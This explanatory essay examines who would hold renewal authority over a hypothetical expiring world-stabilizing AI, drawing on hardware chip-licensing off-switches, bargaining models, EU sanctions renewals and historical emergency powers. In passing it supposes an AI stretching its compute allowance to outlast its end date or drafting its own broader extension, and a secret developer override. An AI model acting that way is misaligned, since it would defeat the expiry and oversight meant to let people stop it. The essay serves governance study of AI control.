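# Who Renews an Expiring World-Stabilizing AI? Renewal Authority as a Source of Power

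## What would an expiring world-stabilizing AI be, and what does it take to renew it?

A world-stabilizing AI is a hypothetical AI powerful enough to prevent catastrophe anywhere on Earth, for example by stopping people from building dangerous AI. An expiring one would hold that power under a mandate, a grant of authority with a stated scope and end date. The authority would end on that date unless someone extended it. The power to extend it is called renewal authority, and whoever held it could matter about as much as the AI itself.

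No world-stabilizing AI exists, so the only things to study are a handful of written proposals and some computer chip-licensing designs that work on a similar principle at a far smaller scale.

### Why anyone would want one

The case for a world-stabilizing AI starts from the expectation that the years around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work, will be dangerous. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, set out a short version in its *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update* (2017). MIRI reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. Nobody can yet say with confidence what such a future looks like, so people need a "stable period" in which to improve their judgement and solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend.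 They will not get one while AGI threatens to destroy them within a few decades, because they will have to make decisions under time pressure. MIRI expected irreversible decisions made that way to turn out catastrophically, so the "acute risk period" has to end first. MIRI thought the most likely way to end it was for a careful project to build an AGI with only the abilities the job requires and use it for a small number of engineering tasks. MIRI did not say in the update what would keep the period stable or who would declare it over.

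The size of the danger is a matter of opinion, because nobody has a record of comparable events to check estimates against. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) collects some of these estimates. In a 2023 survey, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of something going badly wrong on the scale of civilization at 10 to 25%.

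The case for building one very powerful system is that a careful group might build AGI safely, but if everyone else carries on, somebody will sooner or later build an unsafe one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, argued that anything strong enough to stop every other AGI project in the world is too strong for weakness alone to make it safe, in a passage that the AI researcher Andrew Critch quotes in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). His example was an AI that burns all GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs. Writers in this debate call a single world-changing intervention of that kind a pivotal act.

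### Goertzel's AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) gave an early sketch of an AI that would watch over humanity for a limited time, as a nanny watches over children until they grow up. It would be about as far above humans as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge force of robots. Its goals would include abolishing disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of basic goods, and it would prevent technologies that threatened its work. It would have a strong inhibition against rewriting its own goals or rapidly raising its own intelligence. Within 200 years, it would have to hand the world over to a more intelligent AI.

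Goertzel bases the idea on five premises. The first four are that nobody can feasibly halt technological progress, that small groups can do more and more damage with technology, that human monitoring will fall further behind, and that a Nanny is much easier to build than a technology that would reliably bring about a good Singularity, the point at which superhuman AI transforms civilization. The fifth is a value judgement that a permanent or very long restraint on new technology is undesirable, and it is the only one that gives a reason for an end date.

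Goertzel calls the 200-year figure somewhat arbitrary. If the hard problems are still unsolved when the time is up, he suggests launching the Nanny again for another couple of hundred years, perhaps with a more sophisticated condition for handing over control. But he never says in the essay who would launch it, and he gives nobody the power to move the end date. The Nanny itself is a poor candidate because the time limit is among the goals it has a strong inhibition against changing. People have no way to change it either. Goertzel's entire answer to the objection that someone might spot a fatal flaw just after launch, when nobody could undo the mistake, is "Oops." If the solution arrives after 20 years, people have to wait out the other 180.

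One of the Nanny's goals is close to a check on its power: a strong inhibition against actions whose results a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them in advance. But the Nanny itself would estimate what people would oppose, without a vote. Goertzel did consider that the original developers might secretly build in an override so that the system obeyed only them. He replied that rivals who suspected this might capture and torture the developers for the password, and that an open, international, democratic project would make such an override less likely. Whoever ran the relaunch would face the same temptation, but Goertzel does not raise it in that context. A later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, allows for a Nanny that forestalls the Singularity "eternally", which makes the end date optional.

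### Critch's objection, and the reply to it

Critch objects to seeking safety from a single act by a single agent, whether that agent is a person, a company or an AI. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), Critch accepts that AGI could cause extinction and that rival projects, if allowed to continue, will probably produce an unsafe one, but denies that the first lab to build AGI should therefore destroy everyone else's hardware. Such a lab would develop other startling capabilities on the way to AGI, and could demonstrate them to influential outsiders, who could then help to regulate the field. Planning to destroy rivals' hardware also does damage before anyone acts, because competitors who learn of the plan race harder and fear for their safety, and the lab's own staff distrust one another. Critch does not object to humanity having a way to shut down runaway AI in an emergency, only to AGI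 developers planning it. Critch prefers a "pivotal process", in which several states and companies each put part of the safeguard in place.

Readers of the first post pointed out that people who favour pivotal acts mostly doubt that anyone can persuade governments in time, so telling them that humanity ought to do the job does not change their minds. Critch had imagined a worldwide network of devices that would disable computers running rogue AI. In reply to the second post, Yudkowsky asked who would run the network, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. Spreading the work over many institutions does not settle who would be in command.

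MIRI's governance researchers have since moved towards a treaty. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban AI training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, potentially for decades. No AI would be in charge of anything. An executive council, initially made up of only those two countries, would govern the coalition. The halt would last until somebody judged that AI developers could proceed safely.

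### Expiry and revocation

There are two ways to make a grant of power temporary. Under expiry by default, the mandate ends on a set date unless someone acts to continue it. Under revocation, the mandate continues until someone acts to end it. The two rules can give the same result when everyone is attentive and agrees. But if people fail to act because of deadlock or inattention, the mandate ends under the first rule and continues under the second.

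Website certificates are an everyday example. A certificate lets a browser confirm which website it has reached, and it depends on a private key that the site's owner keeps secret. If a thief gets the key, the traditional remedy is to revoke the certificate, which works only if somebody notices the theft and the news reaches browsers. *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026) announced that the certificate issuer Let's Encrypt now offers certificates that last 160 hours, partly to reduce reliance on revocation, which McPherrin calls unreliable. A stolen key for one of these certificates stops working within a week, even if nobody notices the theft.

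The argument applies more strongly to a world-stabilizing AI. To revoke its mandate, people would have to give an unwelcome order to a system strong enough to overpower most resistance, whereas they could let the mandate expire just by not signing a renewal. But expiry works only if something actually stops the AI when the date passes. In Goertzel's sketch, one of the AI's own goals does this, so a fault in its goals could also remove the end date. It would be more robust to put the limit in hardware that the AI needs but does not control.

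### One renewal, from start to finish

Engineers have described most of the necessary steps for a much more modest purpose, keeping control of AI chips after their sale through a technique called offline licensing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that a licence is a cryptographic key that works like a temporary password and unlocks a set amount of computation. Once the chip has used that up, it shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until its operator obtains another licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the scheme as a pause button for governments, provided that a trusted authority controls renewal. These designs were intended for export controls and limits on AI training, so applying them to a world-stabilizing AI is an extrapolation.

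Suppose an AI has a ten-year mandate that nine keyholders can extend. A keyholder is a person, body or state whose cryptographic approval counts towards a renewal. Under a k-of-n threshold, any k of the n keyholders can together approve a renewal. The blocking group, which is the smallest group whose refusal prevents renewal, then has n − k + 1 members. If renewing this mandate takes six of the nine signatures, any four keyholders can prevent renewal by not signing.

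The effect of those numbers depends on whether the mandate expires or has to be revoked. If it had no end date and six of the same nine people had to sign to revoke it, four supporters of the AI could keep it running indefinitely.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a meter on each chip that counts down clock cycles, so it measures use rather than elapsed time. That is good enough for export control, but an AI with a ten-year mandate could make its allowance of clock cycles last twenty years by running its chips half the time. A true end date would need a clock that the AI can't alter.

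The keyholders then review what the AI has done and decide whether it should continue. This review is the reason for requiring renewal, but the hardware cannot check that it took place, because a signature looks the same whether the keyholder read every record or none.

Six of them sign an extension, either with separate signatures or with shares of a single key. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) recommends a quorum of independent parties because anyone who stole a lone signing key could issue unlimited licences.

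The hardware must now accept the extension. In the 2024 design, a licence is a small file containing the number of clock cycles it allows, the chip it is for, and an identification number. The chip checks that the signature matches the regulator's public key, which anyone may know and which can verify signatures but not create them. It also checks that it has not received the identification number before, so nobody can reuse an old licence. If everything matches, the chip adds the new allowance to its meter and the countdown starts over.

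If no valid licence arrives, the meter reaches zero and the chip halts. The equivalent for a mandate would be a lapse, and the resulting state, whether full shutdown or reduced operation, would be the fallback.

The 2024 chip design preferably stores several licences on a chip at once, to avoid needless interruptions. That is sensible in a data centre, but a world-stabilizing AI with several unused approvals could pass one end date after another without anyone making a new decision. Its approval could also lapse without anyone deciding that it should. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* warns that chips would stop working permanently if an attacker destroyed every signing key, and that a cut in communications could keep them from receiving licences that nobody had refused. It suggests backup keys in several places, licences that last for days, and delivery by satellite or on storage devices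 carried to the site.

### A small version: the Kami

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Caroline Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI have made the closest proposal to an expiring mandate, though they want nothing like a world-stabilizing AI. They call their idea a Kami, after the Japanese spirits that each belong to a particular place. Stanger (2026) reports in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* that a Kami serves one defined community, has caps on its computing power and reach, and expires unless the community actively renews it. Stanger imagines a county historical society whose Kami answers residents' questions about deeds, land surveys and old newspapers. Its charter runs for three years, and unless the society's board votes to renew it, the Kami is retired on schedule while the archive stays.

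Stanger invented the historical society as an illustration, but the underlying software is less hypothetical. Tang has described Kami as running on an ordinary laptop and going away, by contract, when it is no longer needed. Tang and Green's website, Civic AI, gives the example of a bot licensed for six weeks of flood relief. In the sixth week it hands its maps, tests and institutional records to the local housing office and switches off. The site treats expiry as a remedy for "zombie agents", systems that keep running because no one turns them off. It also warns that builders grow attached to their systems and resist retiring them, so it prescribes term limits for the human stewards. Communities are supposed to rehearse the handover twice a year.

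All this works because a community can easily do without its Kami. In the podcast *6-Pack of Care* (2025), Tang told Green that a community which has healed or moved on can switch its Kami off "with no regret". An earlier version of Tang and Green's page calls the design "the anti-Singleton architecture", where a singleton is one all-powerful AI. When the flood bot shuts down, a housing office takes over its duty. A world-stabilizing AI would have no such successor unless its designers kept some other protection ready to take over.

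The board also differs from a historical society, whose members vote on a tool that they and their neighbours use, because nine keyholders would be deciding for billions of people who hold no key. Who appoints the board matters too. Stanger points out that Mark Zuckerberg rewrote Facebook's speech rules in January 2025 without consulting its Oversight Board, which the company had set up in 2020 to rule on its content decisions. Even for their local stewards, Tang and Green consider the harder work to be settling who draws the boundaries of "local", who may escalate a problem to a higher level, and what makes those authorities legitimate.

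## Why does the power to renew give leverage over everyone else?

When the renewal date comes, the rules allow each of the nine keyholders on the board only to sign the extension or leave it unsigned. They can't give the AI orders, but they have leverage over everyone else because, if too few of them sign, the AI expires and everyone has to live with the consequences.

### Continuing, ending and setting conditions

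Keyholders acting together can continue the AI's mandate, end it, or attach conditions to their signatures. On the six-of-nine board, any four members can end the mandate by not signing, so they could instead offer to sign in exchange for something they want. Economists use the term "hold-up" for extracting concessions by threatening to refuse.

Hold-up is the most tempting option for a selfish keyholder. Ending the mandate works only once, and the keyholder then has to face the fallback along with everyone else. By setting a condition for renewal, the keyholder can gain something new at every renewal date while the AI keeps running. The concession need not involve the AI. A state might want a trade deal or the release of a prisoner. It might also want the AI to stop inspecting that state's data centres, which would narrow the mandate for one country without a formal vote.

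One keyholder acting alone has much less power on this board. If six of the other eight will sign, the mandate is renewed without the holdout, who decides the outcome only when exactly five others will sign. If all nine had to sign, any keyholder could end the mandate or demand concessions for keeping it, but none could continue it alone.

Some conditions for signing are legitimate, such as requiring the AI's operators to hand over missing records, which is part of the review's purpose. But a keyholder can abuse the position in the same way, by refusing to sign until somebody does a friend a favour, and no cryptographic check could tell the two refusals apart. Requiring keyholders to sign unconditionally would prevent this abuse but also remove the oversight.

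### The agenda-setter model

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied how much someone in this position can demand when the issue is a local budget. In their model, only one official, the "agenda setter", may propose a budget, and the residents vote yes or no. This official could be a school superintendent, for example. If the residents vote no, they get a fallback that the law has fixed in advance, such as last year's budget or no budget at all. The agenda setter wants to spend as much as possible.

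Each voter has an ideal budget and likes a proposal less the further it is from that ideal, in either direction. A voter will approve anything at least as good as the fallback. The setter therefore proposes the largest budget a majority will approve, which can be far more than the majority wants.

Suppose the deciding voter wants to spend $10 million on schools and dislikes overspending exactly as much as underspending. If the fallback is $8 million, which is $2 million too low, the voter will accept anything up to $12 million. If the fallback is zero, the voter will accept up to $20 million, because the alternative is no schools. With an ideal budget m and a fallback q below it, the setter gets 2m − q, so each dollar taken off the fallback adds a dollar to the final budget. If the fallback is at or above the voter's ideal, the setter can't get a budget above the fallback.

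Romer and Rosenthal proved a more general version that does not require symmetry. If the fallback is below what the median voter wants, lowering it further never reduces the budget the setter can get approved, and may raise it.

They also consider a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis suggests that the best size for the new bridge does not depend on the condition of the old one, provided a new one is worth building. But in their model, voters approve a more expensive bridge when the old one is worse. If the old bridge is bad enough, they approve one so expensive that every voter would have preferred a cheaper one.

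Oregon offered a way to test the model. State law set each school district's fallback at a base related to its 1916 spending, plus 6% a year, so some districts had a comfortable fallback and others had none, for reasons unrelated to their current needs. The model predicts that, other things being equal, districts with a low base will now spend more. Romer and Rosenthal were still developing the test in 1978, so their article doesn't report a result.

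The closest parallel to an expiring AI in Romer and Rosenthal's paper is their discussion of "sunset" laws. The US Congress was then considering bills that would have required federal programmes to be justified from scratch at least every five years, so that those that had outlived their use could be ended. Going beyond their formal model, Romer and Rosenthal suggested that such a law might strengthen agencies whose programmes most legislators wanted to keep. An agency that controlled the proposal could ask for a great deal if the alternative was no programme. They thought a fallback budget above zero would control spending on important programmes better.

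An AI that expires by default is like a law with a sunset clause. If expiry means fully shutting down the only thing preventing catastrophe, failing to renew is about as bad as an outcome could be, so whoever makes the last proposal is in a very strong position. That could be a keyholder who demands something in return for signing, or whoever drafts the extension, perhaps the AI's operators or the AI itself. If the draft arrives on the last day with a longer term and a wider scope than before, keyholders who would all have preferred a plain extension may sign it anyway, because the deadline that was supposed to give them power over the AI leaves them no time to write another.

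The model describes an extreme case, with one vote, no rival proposals, and a setter who knows exactly what the voters will accept. Romer and Rosenthal point out that voters who want less spending would gain by breaking the setter's monopoly. A board could break such a monopoly by letting any keyholder propose a plain extension, or by requiring the final text months in advance, and the two sides would then have to bargain.

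### The price of a signature

Suppose one keyholder can block renewal alone, and everyone else wants the AI to continue. Renewal with no conditions is worth 0 to each side. A lapse is worth -30 to the keyholder and -80 to the others, in a unit the two sides can also use for payments. Both sides would rather renew, so they only have to settle how much the others will pay the keyholder to sign.

The others are better off paying anything below 80 than letting the mandate lapse. A keyholder who could make a single final offer, like Romer and Rosenthal's setter, could therefore demand almost all of the 80. If the others could make the final offer, the keyholder would accept a clean renewal and even pay up to 30 for it.

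The mathematician John Nash proposed that bargainers of equal skill would choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains compared with no deal. If the others pay p, the keyholder is 30 + p better off than after a lapse, and the others are 80 − p better off. The product (30 + p)(80 − p) is largest when the two gains are equal, which happens at p = (80 − 30)/2 = 25. Each side is then 55 better off than after a lapse.

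Suppose the designers replace the abrupt shutdown with an orderly wind-down, which cuts the losses to 5 and 10. The payment falls to (10 − 5)/2 = 2.5. The keyholder can still refuse to renew, but has only a tenth of the bargaining power. A few other cases, with invented numbers and the same formula, show what the payment depends on.

| What happens in a lapse | Keyholder's loss | Others' loss | Payment for the signature |
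|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt shutdown | 30 | 80 | 25 |
| Orderly wind-down | 5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Wind-down that mostly protects the keyholder | 5 | 60 | 27.5 |
| Abrupt shutdown, but the keyholder is safe | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Abrupt shutdown from which the keyholder gains 20 | −20 | 80 | 50 |
| Abrupt shutdown that hurts both sides equally | 80 | 80 | 0 |

The price is half the difference between the two losses, so a keyholder who would suffer less from a lapse is more dangerous. One who would profit from a lapse is more dangerous still. A state with its own AI project, for example, might welcome the end of a system that was holding the project back. If it would gain more than 80 from a lapse, the others could not offer enough to change its mind, and the mandate would end.

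A milder fallback usually weakens keyholders by narrowing this difference, but not always. In the third row, the wind-down reduces the total damage from 110 to 65, but the payment rises slightly because most of the benefit goes to the keyholder. Designers who want to weaken hold-up have to protect people without a key first.

The last row is more encouraging. If a lapse would kill everyone, including the keyholder, then refusing to renew would be suicide, and the others have good reason to doubt the threat. But the bargain depends on the losses each side expects. Since experts disagree widely about how dangerous AI is, some keyholders might sincerely believe that the danger has passed and that a lapse would do little harm. They could hold out for more than a colleague who was terrified of a lapse, which gives terrified keyholders a reason to hide their fear.

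Renewal becomes more expensive as more people gain the power to block it. Suppose three keyholders could each block renewal and would each lose 30 in a lapse, while everyone else, bargaining as one party, would lose 80. The four parties would lose 170 in total. Under the four-party version of Nash's solution, each party comes out 42.5 ahead of a lapse, so each keyholder collects 12.5 and everyone else pays 37.5 altogether. On a board where six of nine members must approve renewal, however, four members have to stick together to block it. Everyone else needs only one of them to defect, and any of the four might accept a small payment for fear that a colleague will take it first.

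In Nash's solution the parties always reach a deal, but real negotiators misjudge each other. A keyholder who overestimates how much the others will concede can cause a lapse that nobody wanted.

### The reverse veto

The model takes it for granted that the mandate ends if nobody signs. Under the opposite default, the leverage would belong to other people.

The United Nations Security Council's decisions on sanctions need nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from any of the five permanent members. If the Council imposes sanctions without an end date, it needs a new resolution to lift them, which any permanent member can veto. The legal scholar David Caron called this the "reverse veto" in a 1993 article on the legitimacy of the Council's authority. The Council's 1990 sanctions on Iraq, for instance, had no end date, so either the United States or Britain could keep them in force however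 many other members wanted to lift them.

An end date takes this power away from the sanctions' supporters and gives a similar one to their opponents. The sanctions stop unless the Council votes to renew them, and any permanent member can veto the renewal. Russia vetoed the renewal of the Council's sanctions on Mali in August 2023, and they lapsed.

An end date likewise moves the blocking power of a four-person minority on the AI's board from the AI's supporters to its opponents. Someone who mainly fears an AI that nobody can stop will prefer the end date, but has to accept that a minority can now demand concessions in return for its signatures. The only way to weaken both minorities is to require fewer votes. If the board needs only five of nine votes, blocking a decision also takes five members, but a bare majority can then keep the AI in power.

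### How EU governments used their signatures

The European Union's sanctions on Russia are a real example of an expiring measure whose renewal any keyholder can block. All 27 member states have to agree to extend them, and until recently they had to do so every six months. One set of sanctions freezes the assets of listed people and companies and bans those people from travelling to the EU. Another restricts trade in sectors such as energy and finance. Until December 2025, the same six-monthly vote also kept the assets of Russia's central bank frozen.

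For years, Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary was the most willing to use this position. MIA's *EU agrees to freeze Russian state assets indefinitely* (2025) reported that it repeatedly threatened to stop agreeing to the extensions. It is harder to establish what Hungary obtained, because governments rarely publish the terms of such deals. The EU took the sister of the Russian-Uzbek billionaire Alisher Usmanov off its list in March 2025, and according to h.ua's *ЄС продовжив персональні санкції проти РФ на три роки* (2026), Hungary and Slovakia had led the earlier attempts to get individual Russians removed. In March 2026 the two governments held up renewal again. The Straits Times' *EU extends sanctions against people over Russia’s war on Ukraine* reported that the extension that followed dropped two living people, including Niels Troost, a Dutchman listed for trading Russian oil. The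 timing is consistent with the EU removing people in exchange for agreement to renew, but doesn't prove that it did.

Orbán then lost power, but the bargaining continued. The listings, which by then numbered nearly 3,000, were due to expire on 15 September 2026. Slovakia wanted Usmanov himself removed, and France unexpectedly backed the demand, citing national security. Without an agreement, ambassadors extended the deadline by seven days, according to The Straits Times' *EU envoys extend Russia sanctions by seven days to debate six-month renewal* (2026). Euronews' *EU renews Russia sanctions but removes Usmanov at France's request* (2026) linked France's request to a prisoner release in Azerbaijan, although Deutschlandfunk's *EU verlängert Russland-Sanktionen bis 2029* noted that nobody had officially confirmed this.

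Luxembourg reportedly had a condition too, and would agree to delist Usmanov only if the EU also delisted Mikhail Fridman, a Russian banker who was suing Luxembourg for $16 billion over his frozen assets. On 22 September, hours before the listings would have expired, the governments agreed to remove both men and extend everyone else's listing for 36 months. The Brussels Times' *EU members extend Russia sanctions but delist two oligarchs* (2026) described the extension as what the other side got in return.

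France is one of Ukraine's main supporters and had no apparent wish to end the sanctions, but it still used its signature as leverage when it wanted something else badly enough. This suggests that replacing an awkward keyholder with a friendlier one does not prevent hold-up if each keyholder can still block renewal. Governments that had to approve common rules for AI chips could hold one another up in the same way.

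Latvia's part in the dispute best illustrates the bargaining model. It had the same veto as France and Luxembourg, and at first used it to block any deal that took the two men off the list. But Latvia wanted tougher sanctions, so a lapse would have been far worse for it than losing two names. It eventually abstained, which let the deal through. Poland and the other Baltic states also disliked the terms, and Ukraine's foreign minister called the decision shameful, but none of Ukraine's allies let the sanctions expire over it. The governments that cared most about keeping the sanctions gave way, as the model predicts.

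### Escaping hold-up by removing the end date

EU governments knew the six-monthly votes were hurting them and looked for ways to hold fewer. In June 2026, after the change of government in Hungary, they renewed the economic sanctions for twelve months instead of six, until 31 July 2027. ntv's *EU verlängert Russland-Sanktionen erstmals um zwölf Monate* (2026) reported that this was the first twelve-month renewal. The September deal on listed people went further and replaced what would have been six renewals with one, so nobody can threaten to block the next one until 2029. But a keyholder can reasonably ask for more in return for agreeing to three years than to six months, and the two billionaires were part of what governments conceded to get this deal.

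The EU had already taken a more drastic step with the central bank's money. On 12 December 2025 it decided to hold about €210 billion of Russian state assets for as long as necessary, without a renewal vote every six months. Cook (2025) reported in *EU indefinitely freezes Russian assets* that the purpose was to keep Hungary and Slovakia from using their vetoes. The EU used Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, an emergency provision for economic difficulties that requires a qualified majority of at least 55% of member states with at least 65% of the EU's population. According to European Interest's *EU indefinitely freezes Russian assets to use for Ukraine* (2025), the assets are to stay frozen until Russia stops its aggression and compensates Ukraine.

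The step brought its own problems. The legal analysis *From Security to Economics* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) argues that the freeze is really foreign policy and that Article 122 does not give the Council of the EU, where the governments vote, the power to adopt it. Kreilinger's *Article 122 TFEU* (2025) describes the freeze as temporary but possibly indefinite. SIEPS, the Swedish research institute that published Kreilinger's paper, warned that Article 122 leaves little room for democratic control, and that governments that had strongly opposed the step might retaliate by blocking other decisions that still need unanimity, which would move the hold-up to those votes.

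Ending the six-monthly vote also meant that governments opposed to the freeze now have to persuade the others. Hungary could once have ended the freeze by withholding its agreement. Lifting it early would now presumably take another qualified majority, which a large enough minority of governments could block. This blocking power is a weaker form of Caron's reverse veto, which a single permanent member of the Security Council can use alone.

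A board that had made concessions to win one renewal after another of a world-stabilizing AI would have the same incentive to lengthen the term or drop the end date. It could reasonably argue that each negotiation risked an accidental lapse. But stopping an AI whose mandate had no end date would be harder than releasing a frozen bank account, which cannot resist the government's decision. People who wanted to stop the AI would have to win a vote against its supporters and then get a system stronger than they are to obey the result.

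## How do temporary powers become permanent through renewal?

A mandate can also become permanent without losing its end date, if whoever holds renewal authority renews it every time. Governments have often extended emergency powers this way. We can't predict from their record what would happen with a world-stabilizing AI, but it gives some idea of when an end date restrains powerful people and when renewal is only a formality.

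### Germany's Enabling Act

On 23 March 1933 the German parliament, the Reichstag, passed the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94. It let Adolf Hitler's cabinet make laws without the Reichstag, including laws that departed from the constitution. The act was due to expire on 1 April 1937, or sooner if another government replaced Hitler's.

Hitler needed a two-thirds majority to pass the Enabling Act, and he got it with the help of parties that distrusted him. *Das »Ermächtigungsgesetz« vom 24. März 1933* (Morsey 1992) collects their explanations along with the regime's paperwork. Joseph Ersing of the Catholic Centre Party testified in 1947 that Hitler's assurances had been decisive for his colleagues. Reinhold Maier of the small State Party said that his group had believed none of the promises but had hoped to preserve some form of parliament that might later regain influence.

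The Reichstag survived, but by the end of 1933 the Nazis had banned every other party or seen it dissolve, and all the remaining deputies were National Socialists, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Adolf Hitler at the Lectern in the Kroll Opera House*. As a result, no one who might have opposed the first renewal still had a vote when it came due.

The files in Morsey's collection show that the end date hardly worried the officials in charge of it. In January 1937 the interior ministry drafted a law that would have let Hitler legislate in his own name. Hitler told his cabinet he would rather extend the existing act for now, for psychological reasons and especially because of how it would look abroad. Four days later the Reichstag unanimously extended it until 1941. On 30 January 1939, more than two years before that date, an official sent Hitler a note about it. Hitler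 asked for an extension until May 1943, and the Reichstag passed it the same day. The interior minister, Wilhelm Frick, explained that by then a newly elected Reichstag would be able to make the laws itself.

No election took place. Frick wrote in October 1942 that the war ruled one out, and proposed extending the act for another year. Hitler wanted four years, but then cancelled the Reichstag session that was supposed to approve the extension. In March 1943 an official in Hitler's chancellery listed the remaining options, including letting the act lapse and doing nothing. The official reasoned that the public took laws with Hitler's signature for granted and that only a few lawyers still remembered their legal basis. On 10 May Hitler ordered his government, in a decree with no end date, to go on using its powers. He reserved the right to have the Reichstag confirm the decree, but the Reichstag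 passed no more laws.

The dictatorship became permanent during the first term, before any of the three extensions. The regime needed less than a year to get rid of everyone who could have refused an extension, and the first deadline was four years away. Gerhard Wacke, a jurist writing under the regime in 1944, called the 1943 expiry a mere formality, because nobody could seriously have turned the German state back to early 1933 the next morning. Wacke meant this as praise, but he was right, because a lapse would have restored a constitution that no longer had any institutions to operate it.

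### El Salvador's monthly renewals

El Salvador's state of exception has a much shorter term. Its Legislative Assembly declared it in March 2022, after gangs had killed 62 people in a single day, and has extended it every month since. Article 30 of the constitution, quoted in Infobae's *Asamblea Legislativa aprueba nueva prórroga del Régimen de Excepción en El Salvador* (2026), limits a suspension of rights to 30 days. The Assembly can extend it for the same period if the original circumstances continue. Without an extension, the suspension expires by default and the rights return.

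Article 30 doesn't say how many extensions are allowed. In a 2020 case, the constitutional court held that each one must be reasonable and last no more than 30 days, but that nothing forbids a series of them. President Nayib Bukele's party did not replace the court's judges until May 2021, so he inherited this interpretation.

The Assembly approved the 57th extension on 24 November 2026, which will keep the measure in force until 26 December. Diario Digital Cronio's *Asamblea extiende el régimen de excepción en El Salvador* (2026) reported 57 votes in favour and one against, with two opposition deputies absent. The constitution requires three quarters of all deputies to suspend the right to a defence and the normal limit on detention. That is 45 of the 60 deputies, so blocking the suspension would take 16, and the opposition has three.

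Police can now hold people without a hearing for 15 days, up from 72 hours, and can intercept communications without a judge's order. Officials count more than 93,000 arrests since 2022. AP (2026) reported that Bukele had acknowledged the release of 8,000 innocent people, and that human rights organisations had recorded more than 6,000 complaints and at least 488 deaths in custody.

The government argues that the state of exception should continue because it works. A deputy from Bukele's party put the murder rate at 1.3 per 100,000 people in June 2026, a tiny fraction of what it was a decade earlier. The rate had already fallen steeply between 2015 and 2021, so the state of exception can't explain the whole decline, though people understandably credit it. Infobae's *El Salvador extiende el régimen de excepción por 30 días más* (2026) cites a university poll in which 68.9% wanted the extensions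 to continue, while a little under 30% thought that after four years it was time for permanent alternatives, such as better criminal investigation.

The reasons for renewing have changed as the violence has fallen. In November 2026 ministers cited encrypted messages, extortion, gang members giving orders from abroad, and youth groups that copied the gangs' symbols and rituals, according to Infobae's *El Salvador prorrogó el régimen de excepción ante alertas por reclutamiento* (2026). Earlier in the year the leader of Bukele's deputies had argued that the gangs were weak but might return more aggressively if the state let up. On this reasoning, officials could justify renewal after any month, by citing low violence as proof that the measure works or high violence as proof that the country still needs it. The keyholders of a world-stabilizing AI would face the same problem. If no catastrophe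 happened during its term, they could not tell whether the AI had prevented one or there had been nothing to prevent.

The Assembly has not kept renewing every measure. Over time it stopped suspending freedom of association, as Infobae's *Asamblea de El Salvador prorrogó por 55ª vez el régimen de excepción* (2026) noted, so three rights remain suspended. A refusal to renew would restore those three, but the criminologist Misael Rivas pointed out in Canal 12's *Régimen de excepción* (2026) that people detained over the past four years would still face their court cases and would not automatically go free.

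### American emergencies

In the United States, the president both uses emergency powers and decides whether to renew them. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a national emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. Jimmy Carter declared the oldest surviving one in November 1979, over the hostage crisis in Iran. Later presidents of both parties renewed it, and it was still in effect in 2025. Several dozen emergencies were in force by then, most as the legal basis for sanctions.

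Congress originally kept the power to end an emergency by a simple majority of both houses. The Supreme Court invalidated that arrangement in 1983, so Congress now has to pass a resolution that the president can veto. In February 2019 Donald Trump declared an emergency to get money for a wall on the Mexican border. Congress voted twice that year to end it, but Trump vetoed both resolutions and Congress lacked the two-thirds majority to override him. The emergency had an annual end date, but Trump could renew it, so in practice it continued unless two thirds of Congress voted to revoke it. When the person who benefits from a temporary power can also renew it, the power no longer expires by default, and others must meet a very high threshold to end it.

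Joe Biden ended the wall emergency on his first day in office, in January 2021. The renewals have not made any president's rule permanent, because presidents can't extend their own terms by publishing a notice. That protection works only if they leave when their terms end.

### What the statistics show

Many presidents elsewhere try to stay past their term limits. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2019) traced the strategies of 234 incumbents in 106 countries since 2000. About a third of the presidents who reached the end of their term made a serious attempt to stay, and two thirds of those attempts succeeded, according to an article by the same researchers quoted in Democracy Digest's *How authoritarians subvert constitutional constraints*. So roughly two in nine presidents who reached a term limit got past it. Most used legal means,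 such as amending the constitution or getting judges to reinterpret it, and few did it by banning the opposition.

Courts that had to rule on these attempts mostly approved them. El Salvador fits the pattern. Its constitution barred a president from serving two terms in a row, but in September 2021 the new constitutional judges allowed Bukele to run again. In July 2025 the Assembly abolished the limit. Versteeg and colleagues suggest that broad resistance movements might protect term limits better than courts do.

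These figures are counts and don't establish causes. Presidents who expect to fail probably leave office without trying, so the success rate would be lower if every president tried. Courts may look weak partly because ambitious presidents appoint friendly judges before seeking a ruling. Large protest movements may likewise form mainly where the president is already in trouble.

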